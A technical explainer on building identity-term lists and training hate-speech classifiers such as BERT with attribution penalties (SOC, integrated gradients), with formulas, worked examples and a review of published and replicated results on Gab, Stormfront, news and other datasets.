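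Antoniak and Mimno compared reviews of romance novels with reviews of history books and biographies, repeating the comparison with each of six published lists meant to represent women. One list begins with "woman, women, she, her", another with "lady, nun, heroine, actress", and a third with "baker, counselor, nanny, librarians". They found no significant difference between the genres with some lists and a much larger difference with others. A researcher could therefore reach a different conclusion about the same reviews by using a list from a different paper.

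van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated Antoniak and Mimno's work with their own code, since the original code was not public. They also found that the results for women varied greatly from list to list. Antoniak and Mimno had reported that bias is harder to measure when the two lists being compared are similar in meaning. In the replication, one measure showed this pattern in news and Wikipedia text but not in the book reviews.

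These experiments show that the choice of words can change a measurement of bias. Template, news and swap tests also measure bias with lists of words, so their results may also depend on which words are chosen. The experiments don't show whether the choice of words changes the result of training with an attribution penalty, which uses a list for a different purpose.

### Who decides, and on what basis

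Of the 18 papers that Antoniak and Mimno reviewed, seven took words from the texts they were studying, seven reused lists from earlier bias research, and six borrowed words from the social sciences. In five, the authors picked the words themselves. Three used dictionaries or similar resources, two used crowd workers, and two used government statistics. Some papers combined several sources.

Every source of terms has risks. Authors who pick words themselves can overlook groups they know little about. Crowd workers may add popular stereotypes, and one published list for "ugliness" includes "fat" and "wrinkled". The government statistics came from the United States, but the texts may not have. A reused list may have been carefully tested, but on different texts.

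The toxicity lists have similar origins. Neither Kennedy and colleagues nor Nozza and colleagues describe asking members of the groups concerned to review the terms. Group members are more likely to know which names the group uses for itself, which ones outsiders use, and which ones have become offensive. They may disagree, so someone still has to make the final decision and explain it.

Poor records make these decisions hard to check. Antoniak and Mimno found lists buried in program code, contradictory versions of the same list, and one paper whose full list they could not find. Even a short list can cause confusion. Attanasio and colleagues say Kennedy's list has 24 terms but print 25.

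### Why lists go out of date

New names for groups come into use, and a list can only include the ones its authors know. Dixon's list has "latinx" and "nonbinary", which few people would have thought of in 2000. Its words for age groups include "millenial" but not "Gen Z". By 2026 even the youngest millennials are about 30, so the word no longer stands for young people as it did when Dixon and colleagues wrote their list.

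Existing words also change their meaning or tone. "Queer" was mainly an insult for much of the twentieth century, but many people now use it to describe themselves. "Negro" was once a standard term in the United States, and a list from 1960 would have treated it as an ordinary identity term. It is now widely considered offensive, and it was among the 20 words with the highest attribution in Kennedy's BERT model.

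How often a word appears in abuse can change even when its meaning stays the same. If a news event leads to attacks on a nationality, the next batch of training data may contain far more abusive mentions of that nationality than before. A classifier trained on this data could develop a bias that the previous version didn't have, and this bias may go unnoticed if the test list is as old as the term list.

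Adding a word to the list has no effect until someone retrains the model, but the retraining can start from the existing model. Liu and Avci trained a finished classifier with the penalty for two more passes through the data, and it did almost as well as one trained with the penalty from the beginning.

### A procedure for drafting and updating a list

This procedure combines these researchers' more careful practices with ways to avoid the problems above. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

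1. **Choose the groups before the words.** Start with the groups that the site's rules and the law protect, then add those that appear in user complaints and moderators' decisions. Write down which groups are out of scope and why.

2. **Collect candidates from both people and data.** Ask members of the groups which words they use and encounter. Then train a classifier without a penalty, rank the words in its training data by average attribution, and read well beyond the top 20. Methods that extract terms automatically can add more candidates.

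3. **Add the other forms.** Include singulars, plurals, adjectives, abbreviations and two-word names. Run the finished list through the actual software to make sure that it finds every form, and check the spelling.

4. **Read examples of doubtful words.** Take perhaps 50 random uses of each one from the site where the classifier will run. Keep the word if it often refers to a group in harmless text. Put slurs on a separate list, without a penalty, and check regularly whether the classifier is flagging harmless uses of them.

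5. **Count each term in the training data.** If a term is rare or occurs only in abuse, collect more examples, including harmless ones. Otherwise the penalty will have little to work with.

6. **Get an independent test list.** Ask someone who hasn't seen the term list to write it, preferably with help from members of the groups. Calculate coverage by terms and by mentions, and look for whole groups with no coverage. Add important missing words to the term list, but keep some test terms off it to find out whether the debiasing carries over to unlisted words.

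7. **Record every decision.** For each term, note its source, the reason for including it and the date. Give each version of the list a number, publish it in full, and state which version each model and test used. Antoniak and Mimno recommend similar records for lists used to measure bias, along with a comparison against alternative lists.

8. **Review the list on a fixed schedule and after major events.** Once or twice a year is a reasonable start. Look for unfamiliar group names in recent comments and in posts that moderators restored after an appeal. After each change, retrain the model and run both the old and the new test, since a fix for one group can make results worse for another.

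## Training with a penalty on listed terms

Researchers can use a term list to train a classifier to rely less on the listed words. Training reduces a number called the loss, which is high when the classifier's predictions don't match the labels. An attribution penalty adds to the loss a second number that is high when listed terms have a large effect on the predictions. Kennedy and colleagues designed such a penalty for BERT and measured each term's effect with Sampling-and-Occlusion (SOC).

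### How SOC scores a word

Plain occlusion, the simplest form of attribution, is the change in score from masking a word in its original sentence:

φ(w) = s(x) − s(x∖w)

Here s(x) is the classifier's score for the sentence x, x∖w is the same sentence with the word w masked, and φ(w) is the attribution of w. In BERT, masking replaces the word with padding, a filler symbol with no meaning.

This result depends heavily on the words next to w. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, give the example of a review containing "not interesting". Masking "interesting" breaks up the negative phrase and makes the review less negative, so plain occlusion scores "interesting" as a negative word. Similarly, masking the identity term "gay" in "gay people are vermin" turns an attack on a group into a vaguer insult. The score should drop, but plain occlusion attributes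 the whole drop to "gay".

Jin and colleagues developed SOC to estimate how much a word matters regardless of its immediate neighbours:

1. Choose a word w and a window of N neighbouring words.
2. Have a language model sample K sets of replacements for these neighbours that fit the word and the rest of the sentence.
3. Score each of the K new sentences twice, once with w and once with w masked.
4. Subtract the second score from the first and average the K differences.

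As a formula, with xₖ for the k-th new sentence:

φ(w) = (1/K) Σ [s(xₖ) − s(xₖ∖w)]

Real sentences containing the same word could also supply varied neighbouring words, but many words and phrases are too rare in the training data. Jin and colleagues therefore trained a small language model on the data and sampled neighbouring words from it. Replacing the neighbouring words with padding worked much less well.

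Another shortcut is to give the classifier the word on its own, but classifiers can behave very differently on isolated words than on sentences. To show this, Jin and colleagues trained a classifier on ordinary sentences plus single words with reversed labels. It remained as accurate as before on full sentences, but its scores for isolated words were reversed, while SOC still gave sensible results.

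To compare SOC with plain occlusion, they measured how closely each method's word scores matched the weights of a simple word-count classifier. For a BERT model trained on film reviews, the correlation was 0.22 with plain occlusion and 0.63 with SOC. This test somewhat favours SOC, because a word-count classifier also gives each word a single weight regardless of context. But SOC also agreed better with people's ratings of whole phrases (0.66 against 0.41).

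### The penalty and a worked example

Kennedy and colleagues train the classifier to minimise

loss = classification loss + α Σ φ(w)²

The sum runs over the words w in the text that are on the term list S. The number α sets the strength of the penalty. *Reproducibility Report* (Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick, 2021), an independent re-run of the experiments, gives the same formula.

The score s is BERT's raw output for "hate" minus its raw output for "not hate". A score of zero means the model assigns both labels equal probability, and each additional point multiplies the odds of hate by about 2.7.

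Here is an invented example. The training data contains the harmless sentence "My gay neighbour sings in a queer choir". The term list includes "gay" but not "queer", as is true of the list that Kennedy and colleagues used. SOC replaces one word on each side of "gay" and takes three samples:

| Sampled sentence | Score with "gay" | Score with "gay" masked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our gay cousin sings in a queer choir | 0.9 | −0.5 | 1.4 |
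| The gay teacher sings in a queer choir | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| That gay guy sings in a queer choir | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.1 |

The average difference is 1.1, so the word "gay" roughly triples the model's predicted odds of hate. At α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 1.1² = 0.121.

Suppose "queer" has an attribution of 1.3 in the same sentence. It affects the prediction more than "gay" does, but it adds nothing to the penalty because it isn't on the list. If it were listed, it would add 0.1 × 1.3² = 0.169, bringing the penalty to 0.290.

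Squaring the attributions makes the penalty disproportionately larger for large attributions than for small ones, so training reduces the large ones first. It also makes negative attributions add to the penalty, which discourages the classifier from treating a listed term as a sign that a text is harmless.

The penalty usually shrinks an attribution without eliminating it, because relying on the term may still help the classifier match its training labels. Suppose reducing the attribution φ raises the classification loss by 0.2 per unit. Reducing φ slightly lowers the penalty by 2αφ per unit, so training stops reducing φ when 2αφ = 0.2. This happens at φ = 1 when α = 0.1, and at φ = 0.1 when α = 1.

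### Why the method depends on its list

Training adjusts the classifier's parameters, the millions of numbers that determine its output. To decide how to change each one, it uses the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The gradient of the penalty in the example is

2α φ(gay) ∇φ(gay)

where ∇φ(gay) contains one number per parameter, showing how strongly that parameter affects the attribution of "gay". The attribution of "queer" doesn't appear anywhere in this expression. However large it is, the penalty never corrects it directly.

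"Queer" can still benefit indirectly, because the two words share most of the classifier's parameters. In the simplest kind of training, one step of size η based on the penalty changes the attribution of "queer" by approximately

−2ηα φ(gay) × [∇φ(gay) · ∇φ(queer)]

The dot means multiplying the two numbers for each parameter and adding the results. If the classifier processes the two words in similar ways, this sum is positive and the attribution of "queer" falls with that of "gay". If the words depend on different parameters, the sum is close to zero and the attribution of "queer" barely changes. If the sum is negative, the attribution of "queer" rises.

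BERT represents words with similar uses in similar ways, so the penalty may also help somewhat with words close in meaning to a listed term. It is less likely to help with words for a different kind of group. Attanasio and colleagues note that reducing bias for words such as "woman" and "wife" will not address bias about religion, so developers have to decide in advance which vulnerable groups appear in their data.

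The penalty can also increase bias against unlisted identity terms. When it reduces a listed term's influence on predictions, the classifier must rely on other evidence to fit the labels of hateful posts that contain the term. Ideally it learns to use the insults and threats in those posts, but an unlisted identity term may work just as well.

To see how this can happen, suppose a classifier scores each post by adding up a fixed weight for each word. Masking a word lowers the score by that word's weight, so the word's attribution equals its weight. Suppose also that "gay" has a weight of 1.1 and "queer" a weight of 1.3, and that many hateful training posts contain both words, which together add 2.4 to the score.

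Training can now lower the weight of "gay" to zero and raise that of "queer" to 2.4. Posts with both words get the same score as before, but the penalty falls from 0.121 to zero. In a harmless post that mentions only "queer", the word now multiplies the predicted odds of hate by 11 instead of about 4. Harmless training posts containing only "queer" would counteract this shift, so the risk is greatest for words that rarely occur in such posts.

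BERT is far more complicated, and the formula alone can't settle whether unlisted words improve or get worse. Kennedy and colleagues provide some evidence from their Gab model. They ranked words by average attribution before and after training with the penalty:

| Word | On the term list? | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| muslim | yes | 20 | 1,875 |
| homosexuality | yes | 12 | 1,380 |
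| islam | yes | 11 | 893 |
| jews | yes | 6 | 779 |
| mexican | yes | 18 | 69 |
| muhammad | no | 15 | 650 |
| negro | no | 19 | 365 |
| mosques | no | 4 | 264 |
| niro | no | 14 | 748 |
| nitrous | no | 17 | 614 |

"Muhammad" and "mosques" fell a long way even though they weren't on the list, as would happen if they shared representations with "muslim" and "islam". But "niro" and "nitrous", which are unrelated to any listed group, fell even further than "mosques". All ten words started in the top 20, where a word has little room to rise, so some would probably have dropped in any retrained model. Comparing this model with a second BERT model trained without the penalty would show how much of the change was due to chance.

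No listed term remained in the top 20. "Traitor", "poisoned" and "infection" moved up into it, and Kennedy and colleagues take such changes as a sign that the model had learned from the context of identity terms. That explanation fits "stayed", "alive" and "ought" less well, and they also moved up into the top 20.

An anti-gay slur rose from 37th place to second. Some of the weight of "gay" and "homosexuality" may have shifted to this unlisted word, although a ranking can't prove it. A classifier that relies more on a slur will usually be right, but the same shift towards "queer" would cause more false positives.

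### Why the penalty differs from deleting the word

A classifier trained with the penalty still takes the whole text as input, unlike one whose input excludes the listed terms, and it doesn't need the term list after training. Whether it can still use a listed term depends on how the penalty measures attribution.

The SOC penalty applies to an average over many possible neighbours. Suppose that masking "gay" lowers the score by 0.9 in half of the sampled sentences and raises it by 0.9 in the other half. These changes average to zero, so φ is zero even though the word affects every prediction. A classifier can therefore learn that a word matters in certain combinations without generally treating it as evidence of hate. For example, it can give "send the Muslims back" a higher score than "send the parcels back".

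The drawback of this freedom is that a term's average effect can be zero even if the term changes the scores of individual harmless sentences. The average also depends on the sentences the language model tends to produce. If that model learned from Gab posts, the average could be close to zero for sentences typical of Gab, while the term still raised the scores of newspaper articles.

Kennedy and colleagues also tried plain occlusion as a penalty. This method doesn't average over samples, so the penalty on a training sentence is zero only if masking the listed term leaves that sentence's score unchanged. In principle, this pushes the classifier to ignore the term altogether, as deletion does. On Gab, however, deletion caused the classifier to miss more hate speech, while plain occlusion mainly caused it to flag more harmless posts.

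### The earlier version with integrated gradients

Liu and Avci had published a similar penalty a year earlier. Their classifier was a convolutional network, an older design that detects informative sequences of two to four words. They measured attribution with integrated gradients, which doesn't mask words.

Integrated gradients works on the embeddings, the numbers that represent each word. It starts from a baseline, an input designed to tell the classifier nothing, and gradually changes its numbers into those of the real text. For each number i, the attribution is

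IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Here f is the classifier's output, x is the real text and x′ is the baseline. As t goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the text. The fraction inside the integral measures how sensitive the output is to the number xᵢ at each point on that line. Liu and Avci approximated the integral by averaging this sensitivity over 50 steps, then multiplied the average by the total change in xᵢ. A word's attribution is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its embedding.

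Measuring sensitivity only at the end of the path is simpler but can be misleading. If a text has a toxicity score of 0.99, a small change to any word may make almost no difference, even if one word caused the high score. Measuring along the whole path also covers the region where the score was still rising. The attributions of all the words add up to the difference between the text's score and the baseline's score.

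Liu and Avci then added this penalty to the classification loss:

λ Σ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

The sum covers every word in the text, aᵢ is the word's attribution, tᵢ is its target, and λ has the same role as α. The target is zero for listed identity terms. For every other word, the target is the word's own attribution, so the difference is zero and the word adds nothing to the sum. This method therefore depends on the list in the same way as SOC.

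They set λ to one million, which makes the penalty strict even for small attributions, which are on a probability scale. An attribution of 0.001 adds 1,000,000 × 0.001² = 1 to the loss, more than the classification loss of 0.69 for a prediction no better than a coin toss. After training, the five example terms they report all had average attributions between −0.001 and 0.001.

Integrated gradients divides the joint effect of two words between them. If "gay" affected the score only in combination with another word, it would normally still receive part of the credit, so the penalty would discourage this use too. Liu and Avci compare their method to "soft ablation" because the classifier can still use the information in identity terms, but doing so increases the training loss. They also tested replacing every identity term with the same symbol, which removes all differences between the terms.

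The penalty also changed how the classifier represented the words. Before debiasing, the words with embeddings closest to that of "gay" were mostly swear words. Afterwards, the closest match was the padding symbol, and most of the others were unrelated words such as "tweaking" and "desire". Liu and Avci had set up training so that the penalty didn't adjust the embeddings directly. Instead, the classification loss adjusted them as the rest of the network changed.

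SOC is easier to use for training because it only requires the classifier's scores for different versions of a text. Integrated gradients is computed from gradients, so training with it requires calculating gradients of gradients, which is much slower.

### Penalties based on other attribution methods

Wang and colleagues tested the same idea with several attribution methods, including plain occlusion, simple gradients and attention (the weights that BERT uses to combine information from different words). They left out three methods because their results are hard to differentiate, which makes it difficult to calculate how to change the model's parameters during training. They used integrated gradients only with BERT and only for race, because it took so much time and memory.

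Their penalty averages the squared attributions of the listed terms in a text, while Kennedy and colleagues add them up. If a text contains four listed terms, each with a squared attribution of 1, the sum is 4 and the average is 1. Texts that name many groups therefore have more influence on training when the penalty is a sum.

A penalty can also make its own measure of attribution less trustworthy, because the classifier may learn to produce low attributions while still treating groups differently. Wang and colleagues tested this by checking whether identity terms still had higher attributions in the predictions that changed most when they swapped the group. Attention became much worse at identifying these biased predictions in models trained with a penalty on attention, but occlusion remained useful in all their debiased BERT models. Developers should therefore check a debiased model with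 a different attribution method or, better, a swap test.

Other researchers penalise the gap between the classifier's attributions and a human explanation, so they don't need a term list. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026), the explanation is the set of words that annotators marked as important. The extra loss applies only to texts labelled as detrimental, so it doesn't directly correct a classifier that relies on "gay" in a harmless sentence. The penalty from Kennedy and colleagues, by contrast, applies to any text with a listed term. Using human explanations also requires annotators to mark words in many training texts, which is usually more work than writing a list.

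### Practical settings

The right penalty strength, α, depends on the attribution method and on the size of the classification loss, so a value from one paper may be far too weak or too strong in another setting. Kennedy and colleagues report results for 0.1 and 1. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 100 for most methods, but only from 0.002 to 0.01 for occlusion, which was more sensitive. The weighting of the training examples also matters. On Gab, Kennedy and colleagues made each hateful post count ten times as much as a harmless one because hateful posts were scarce. This increases the classification loss on hateful posts, so a given α has relatively less effect on them.

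Developers usually try several penalty strengths and compare the results on validation data, a set of labelled texts kept out of training. Liu and Avci tried powers of ten up to 100 million and chose the value with the best F1, a score that combines how much toxic text a model catches with how often its flags are correct. Ordinary validation data has the same imbalances as the training data, so choosing by F1 may favour a penalty that is too weak. For each measure of bias, Wang and colleagues instead chose the value that best balanced that measure with accuracy, so their best results for different measures may come from different models.

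A larger window removes the influence of more neighbouring words. Jin and colleagues used ten words and found that results stopped improving once the window was fairly large, probably because distant words rarely affect each other. Kennedy and colleagues used a window of 20 to analyse finished models but only five during training. With a window of five, an insult further from the listed term stays in every sampled sentence, so any interaction between the two still counts towards the term's attribution.

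**Number of samples.** Each sample requires two runs of the classifier for every listed term in a text, and training has to repeat them as the classifier changes. Kennedy and colleagues therefore used five samples in training, compared with 20 for analysis. This makes the attributions noisier, and it also changes what the penalty discourages. If the differences vary between sampled sentences with variance σ², the squared average of K independent samples is expected to be

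φ² + σ²/K

The second part penalises the classifier when the term's effect on the score varies with context. In the earlier case where "gay" changes the score by 0.9 in either direction, φ is zero and σ² is 0.81. At α = 0.1, the expected penalty is 0.081 with one sample, about 0.016 with five and 0.004 with 20. Using more samples therefore lets a listed term's effect vary more with context.

**Words split into pieces.** *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) notes that BERT splits some identity terms into pieces. For example, a model might split "nonbinary" into "non" and "binary". A program that checks one piece at a time against the list would miss the term, and one that penalised only "non" could affect unrelated words.

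The safest approach is to find a term's full sequence of pieces and mask them together. SOC can score a phrase as easily as a single word, so this also works for two-word terms such as "middle eastern". Methods that score each piece separately need a rule for combining the scores. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* combines them into one score per word.

Splitting words into pieces also affects how much text the window covers. In INK Lab's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), the published code for SOC, the language model for BERT works with pieces instead of whole words, so a window of five can cover fewer than five words, especially in posts full of slang, misspellings or rare names.

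## What the penalty achieves when the list fits the test

An attribution penalty should work best when the term list contains every identity term that matters. Most published tests come close to this, because the researchers tested the model with the same words they had penalised in training. Their results therefore indicate roughly how much debiasing a developer can hope for from a complete list.

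### The original experiments on Gab and Stormfront

Kennedy and colleagues tested the SOC penalty on two datasets. The first is a random sample of Gab posts. They counted a post as hateful if annotators had marked it as degrading people or calling for violence. The training set had 24,353 posts, of which 8% were hateful. The test set had 1,586 posts about many kinds of group, of which 372 (23%) were hateful. The second consists of single sentences from Stormfront, with 7,896 for training (1,059 hateful) and 1,998 for testing (246 hateful).

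They also ran the Gab models on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained listed terms, and the Stormfront models on 5,000 such articles. News accuracy is the share of these articles that a model didn't flag.

They trained each model ten times because results vary by chance between runs. The table shows the averages, in per cent. The numbers after ± are standard deviations, which measure how much the runs differed.

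| Model | Gab F1 | News accuracy (Gab model) | Stormfront F1 | News accuracy (Stormfront model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated BERT | 67.91 ± 3.1 | 77.79 ± 4.8 | 55.44 ± 2.9 | 92.29 ± 4.1 |
| Listed terms deleted | 63.44 ± 3.1 | 89.78 ± 3.8 | 54.60 ± 1.7 | 92.47 ± 3.4 |
| Plain occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.14 ± 3.2 | 89.43 ± 4.3 | 53.82 ± 1.3 | 95.39 ± 2.3 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.52 ± 1.3 | 83.16 ± 5.0 | 55.55 ± 1.1 | 93.93 ± 3.6 |
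| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.67 ± 2.5 | 90.06 ± 2.6 | 54.97 ± 1.1 | 95.40 ± 2.0 |

On Gab, the stronger SOC penalty raised news accuracy by 12 points. With ten runs per model, chance would typically shift this difference by less than two points, so the improvement is clear. The weaker penalty raised news accuracy by five points, which is also probably more than chance would explain. The weaker penalty's 1.6-point gain in F1 is less certain, because chance would typically shift that difference by about one point.

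The averages can be converted into approximate numbers of posts and articles, which makes the trade-offs easier to see:

| Gab model | Hateful posts caught (of 372) | Harmless posts flagged (of 1,214) | News articles flagged (of 12,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated BERT | 249 | 107 | 2,776 |
| Listed terms deleted | 223 | 107 | 1,278 |
| Plain occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 259 | 169 | 1,321 |
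| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 257 | 109 | 2,105 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 258 | 143 | 1,243 |

Deletion and the stronger SOC penalty reduced false positives on news text by about the same amount. But the model caught 26 fewer hateful posts than unmitigated BERT with deletion, and nine more with the penalty. This is the best evidence that a penalty is better than deletion.

With the stronger penalty, the model flagged 143 harmless posts on Gab itself, up from 107. Kennedy and colleagues don't analyse these extra errors. They may occur because a model that relies less on group names relies more on insults, so it flags more posts that are rude but don't attack a group.

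Deleting the listed terms also gives a rough idea of how many false positives they had caused. BERT still flagged about 10% of the articles with all 25 terms deleted, so something else must have triggered those errors, such as unlisted identity terms or reports of violence. The model with the stronger SOC penalty also flagged about 10%, so the penalty seems to have prevented most of the false positives caused by the listed terms.

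Stormfront left less room for improvement. Unmitigated BERT wrongly flagged about 390 of the 5,000 articles. The stronger SOC penalty reduced this to about 230 and barely changed F1. The drop in false flags is roughly twice what chance would typically produce, so the evidence is weaker than for Gab.

Kennedy and colleagues also tested each model on the other site's data. With the stronger penalty, the Gab model's F1 on Stormfront fell from 42.84 to 39.20, more than chance would explain. The Stormfront model's F1 on Gab rose from 53.80 to 56.82, but the runs varied so much that this gain is uncertain. A model that learns to handle newspaper articles better doesn't necessarily get better at recognising hate on another site. Identity terms may be a useful shortcut on Stormfront, where hostile mentions of some groups are common.

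### Deleting some of the terms

In a separate experiment, Kennedy and colleagues deleted anywhere from none to all 25 of the listed terms. They used the simple word-count classifier instead of BERT, and tried five random sets of terms for each number of deletions. As news accuracy rose, the classifier became worse at detecting hate. Deleting all 25 terms raised news accuracy from 75.61% to 89.72% but lowered F1 from 59.60 to 53.37.

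This experiment varied how many identity terms the debiasing covered, but it used a word-count classifier, which lacks BERT's shared parameters. It therefore isn't a good guide to how the SOC penalty would perform with an incomplete list.

### The limits of the newspaper test

Kennedy and colleagues selected the test's news articles using the same terms that they penalised in training, so every article contained at least one listed term. An article about Sikhs or refugees could be included only if it also contained one of those terms. The results therefore can't show whether the penalty reduced or increased false positives for groups missing from the list.

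The test also had no comparison group of articles without listed terms. News accuracy would rise if a model became less likely to flag any newspaper prose, whether or not it contained a listed term. The Gab results make a general drop in flagging unlikely, because the model with the stronger penalty flagged about 400 Gab posts, compared with about 360 for unmitigated BERT. But newspaper articles are so different from Gab posts that the model could still have become less likely to flag news in general. A better test would include articles on similar subjects that don't mention any listed term.

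Developers also have to choose the strength of the penalty, α. On Gab, α = 0.1 gave the best F1, while α = 1 gave the best news accuracy. A site that removes posts automatically might prefer the stronger penalty if many of its users discuss their own identity, but it should check for new false positives on its own posts as well as on news articles.

### Repeating the experiments

Purohit and colleagues re-ran the experiments using the original code as a starting point. They tested SOC on Gab only at α = 0.1 and on Stormfront only at α = 1:

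| Measure | Original: BERT | Original: with SOC | Re-run: BERT | Re-run: with SOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab F1 | 67.91 | 69.52 | 60.14 | 64.24 |
| News accuracy (Gab model) | 77.79 | 83.16 | 70.48 | 74.56 |
| Stormfront F1 | 55.44 | 54.97 | 56.54 | 56.93 |
| News accuracy (Stormfront model) | 92.29 | 95.40 | 91.87 | 90.86 |

In the re-run, all the Gab scores were lower, but the penalty still improved both F1 and news accuracy. On Stormfront, news accuracy fell slightly instead of rising. These results support the benefit of the weaker penalty on Gab but not the claimed improvement on Stormfront. The largest gain in the original paper, from α = 1 on Gab, still has no independent check.

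Plain occlusion did better in the re-run. On Gab, it raised news accuracy from 70.48% to 90.23%, an even larger gain than in the original experiments. It again made the model's flags less reliable, and only about half of the Gab posts the model flagged were hateful.

Purohit and colleagues say they couldn't confirm one of the original claims about Gab, that a model with the SOC penalty catches much more hate speech than a model with deleted terms. But their figures support the claim, since the model with the penalty caught 66% of hateful posts and the other caught 56%, a slightly wider gap than in the original. They may have rejected it because their scores were lower than the original ones.

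Their figures need some caution. For plain occlusion on Gab, they report an average precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) of 49.78% and an average recall (the share of hateful posts that the model catches) of 60.34%. With those values, the average F1 over the same runs can't be higher than 54.55%, but they report 56.45%. They also say they didn't have time to run the SOC model as often as they wanted.

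They then tried the penalty on a new set of tweets, with 6,555 for training. F1 rose from 51.58 to 66.38 with SOC and to 69.09 with plain occlusion. F1 did not rise nearly as much on Gab or Stormfront. These figures measure only how well the models detect hate speech, not whether the penalty reduced bias.

Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2022), in *Utilizing Subjectivity Level to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxic Comments Classification*, compared unmitigated BERT with BERT plus the SOC penalty on four datasets, with ten runs each:

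| Dataset | Number of texts | F1, BERT | F1, with SOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront | 10,703 | 58.11 | 58.85 |
| Twitter (racism and sexism) | 18,625 | 77.80 | 77.80 |
| Twitter (abuse and hate) | 42,314 | 76.37 | 76.43 |
| Wikipedia comments | 159,571 | 76.80 | 75.48 |

These results and the earlier experiments suggest that the penalty usually has little effect on F1. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it didn't help on the Wikipedia comments because BERT had already learned enough from such a large dataset. They didn't report false positives for the SOC model, so their comparison doesn't show whether the penalty reduced bias.

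They also object to the idea behind the penalty, because identity terms can be essential to a sentence's meaning. In their example, "children cannot drive" states a fact, while "women cannot drive" can be sexist. A model that ignored both nouns couldn't tell the sentences apart. This is a strong objection to deleting identity terms, but a weaker one to the SOC penalty, which still lets "women" matter in certain contexts. The small changes in F1 suggest that the penalty seldom removes much useful information.

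Their alternative gives BERT an extra score for how subjective a comment is, but only when the comment contains one of the same 25 terms. On the larger Twitter dataset, one version of this method had an F1 of 80.00. Adding the SOC penalty lowered F1 to 76.87, close to the result for the penalty alone, so combining two debiasing methods can cancel out the benefit of one of them.

### Penalties built on other attribution methods

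In 2025 Wang and colleagues tested attribution penalties on BERT and RoBERTa with several attribution methods. They trained separate models on comments about race (8,000 comments), gender (8,000) and religion (6,300). The comments came from Civil Comments and from a dataset Jigsaw released for a public competition. Both datasets draw on the same comment archive, so results on the second aren't a fully independent check.

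The term list again fitted the test, because they penalised the same vocabulary that they used to select and swap the test comments, except in one side experiment with a few pronouns. They didn't test SOC, and they simplified plain occlusion by masking all the identity terms in a comment at once. Their results therefore apply more to attribution penalties in general than to Kennedy and colleagues' exact method.

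To choose α, they calculated

balance = 2 × accuracy × fairness / (accuracy + fairness)

where fairness is 100 minus the chosen measure of bias. Suppose one value of α gives an accuracy of 80% and a bias of 10 points, so fairness is 90 and the balance is 84.7. A higher α gives an accuracy of 76% and a bias of 2 points, for a balance of 85.6. This rule selects the higher α, whereas choosing by accuracy alone would select the lower one and leave most of the bias in place.

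The penalties worked best on the gap in false negative rates, which fell substantially for race, gender and religion. They also reduced the accuracy gap for gender, individual unfairness for race, and all the gaps between groups for religion.

Penalties on attention and on input × gradient gave the best balance between accuracy and fairness. Input × gradient is a simpler method related to integrated gradients. It multiplies each number in a word's embedding by how sensitive the prediction is to that number. For gender, a penalty on the gradient alone raised accuracy while reducing individual unfairness and the gaps in accuracy and false negative rates. On the combined score, attribution penalties almost always matched or beat both unmitigated models and older debiasing methods.

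The results for integrated gradients, which Wang and colleagues tested only for race, show that the improvement depends on the measure. For each row of this table, they chose α to suit that row's measure of bias:

| Measure of bias (in points) | Unmitigated BERT | With penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy | 1.63 | 3.34 | 78.55% |
| Gap in false positive rates | 1.04 | 3.34 | 78.55% |
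| Gap in false negative rates | 8.85 | 2.14 | 77.98% |
| Individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 78.37% |

BERT had an accuracy of 78.97% without the penalty, so adding it lowered accuracy by at most one point. The gap in false negative rates fell by three quarters, but the gap in false positive rates tripled. The latter started at only about one point, so it had almost no room to shrink.

This is consistent with the news results on Gab because the two tests measure different things. Kennedy and colleagues counted how many harmless texts a model flagged, while Wang and colleagues measured whether it made more errors about one group than another. A model that wrongly flags 30% of harmless comments about black people and 30% of those about white people has no gap in false positive rates, but it still flags far too many harmless comments. A developer whose users complain about deleted posts needs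 to measure how often the model flags harmless texts, as well as whether its errors differ between groups.

### Combining a penalty with group-swapped data

Wang and colleagues found that training BERT on copies of comments with the groups swapped reduced individual unfairness more than any other established method they tried. They then combined the swapped copies with a penalty on input × gradient. The L1 version of the penalty uses the absolute values of a word's attribution numbers, and the L2 version uses their squares, which puts more weight on large values.

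| Individual unfairness (in points) | Swapped data alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, L1 penalty | 0.548 | 1.474 | 0.001 |
| Race, L2 penalty | 0.548 | 2.760 | 0.210 |
| Gender, L1 penalty | 0.489 | 0.552 | 0.001 |
| Gender, L2 penalty | 0.490 | 0.639 | 0.368 |

The combination was better than either method alone in all four cases. With the L1 penalty, swapping the group almost never changed the prediction. The listed terms may have had almost no effect on the model's predictions, which would make it similar to a model trained with those terms deleted.

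However, Wang and colleagues report only individual unfairness for these combinations. They don't report accuracy or the gaps between groups, and swapped data alone had widened some of those gaps. The combination looks promising, but developers would need to check all three measures before relying on it.

### Whether a penalty hides bias without removing it

A penalty produces low attributions, which may lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that the model is unbiased, as Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues argued in *You Shouldn't Trust Me* (2020). Wang and colleagues report that Dimanov's group also found that reducing the influence of sensitive information could make a model both less accurate and less fair.

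BERT can assign little attention to the word "Muslim" and still base its prediction on the group. It processes a text in layers, and each layer mixes information from different words. By the later layers, the numbers that represent a neighbouring word may already contain information about "Muslim", and the model can use those instead.

The objection doesn't undermine results based on a model's predictions rather than its attributions. On Gab, the model with the stronger SOC penalty flagged less than half as many news articles as unmitigated BERT. Individual unfairness, which measures changes in predictions, fell for race in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

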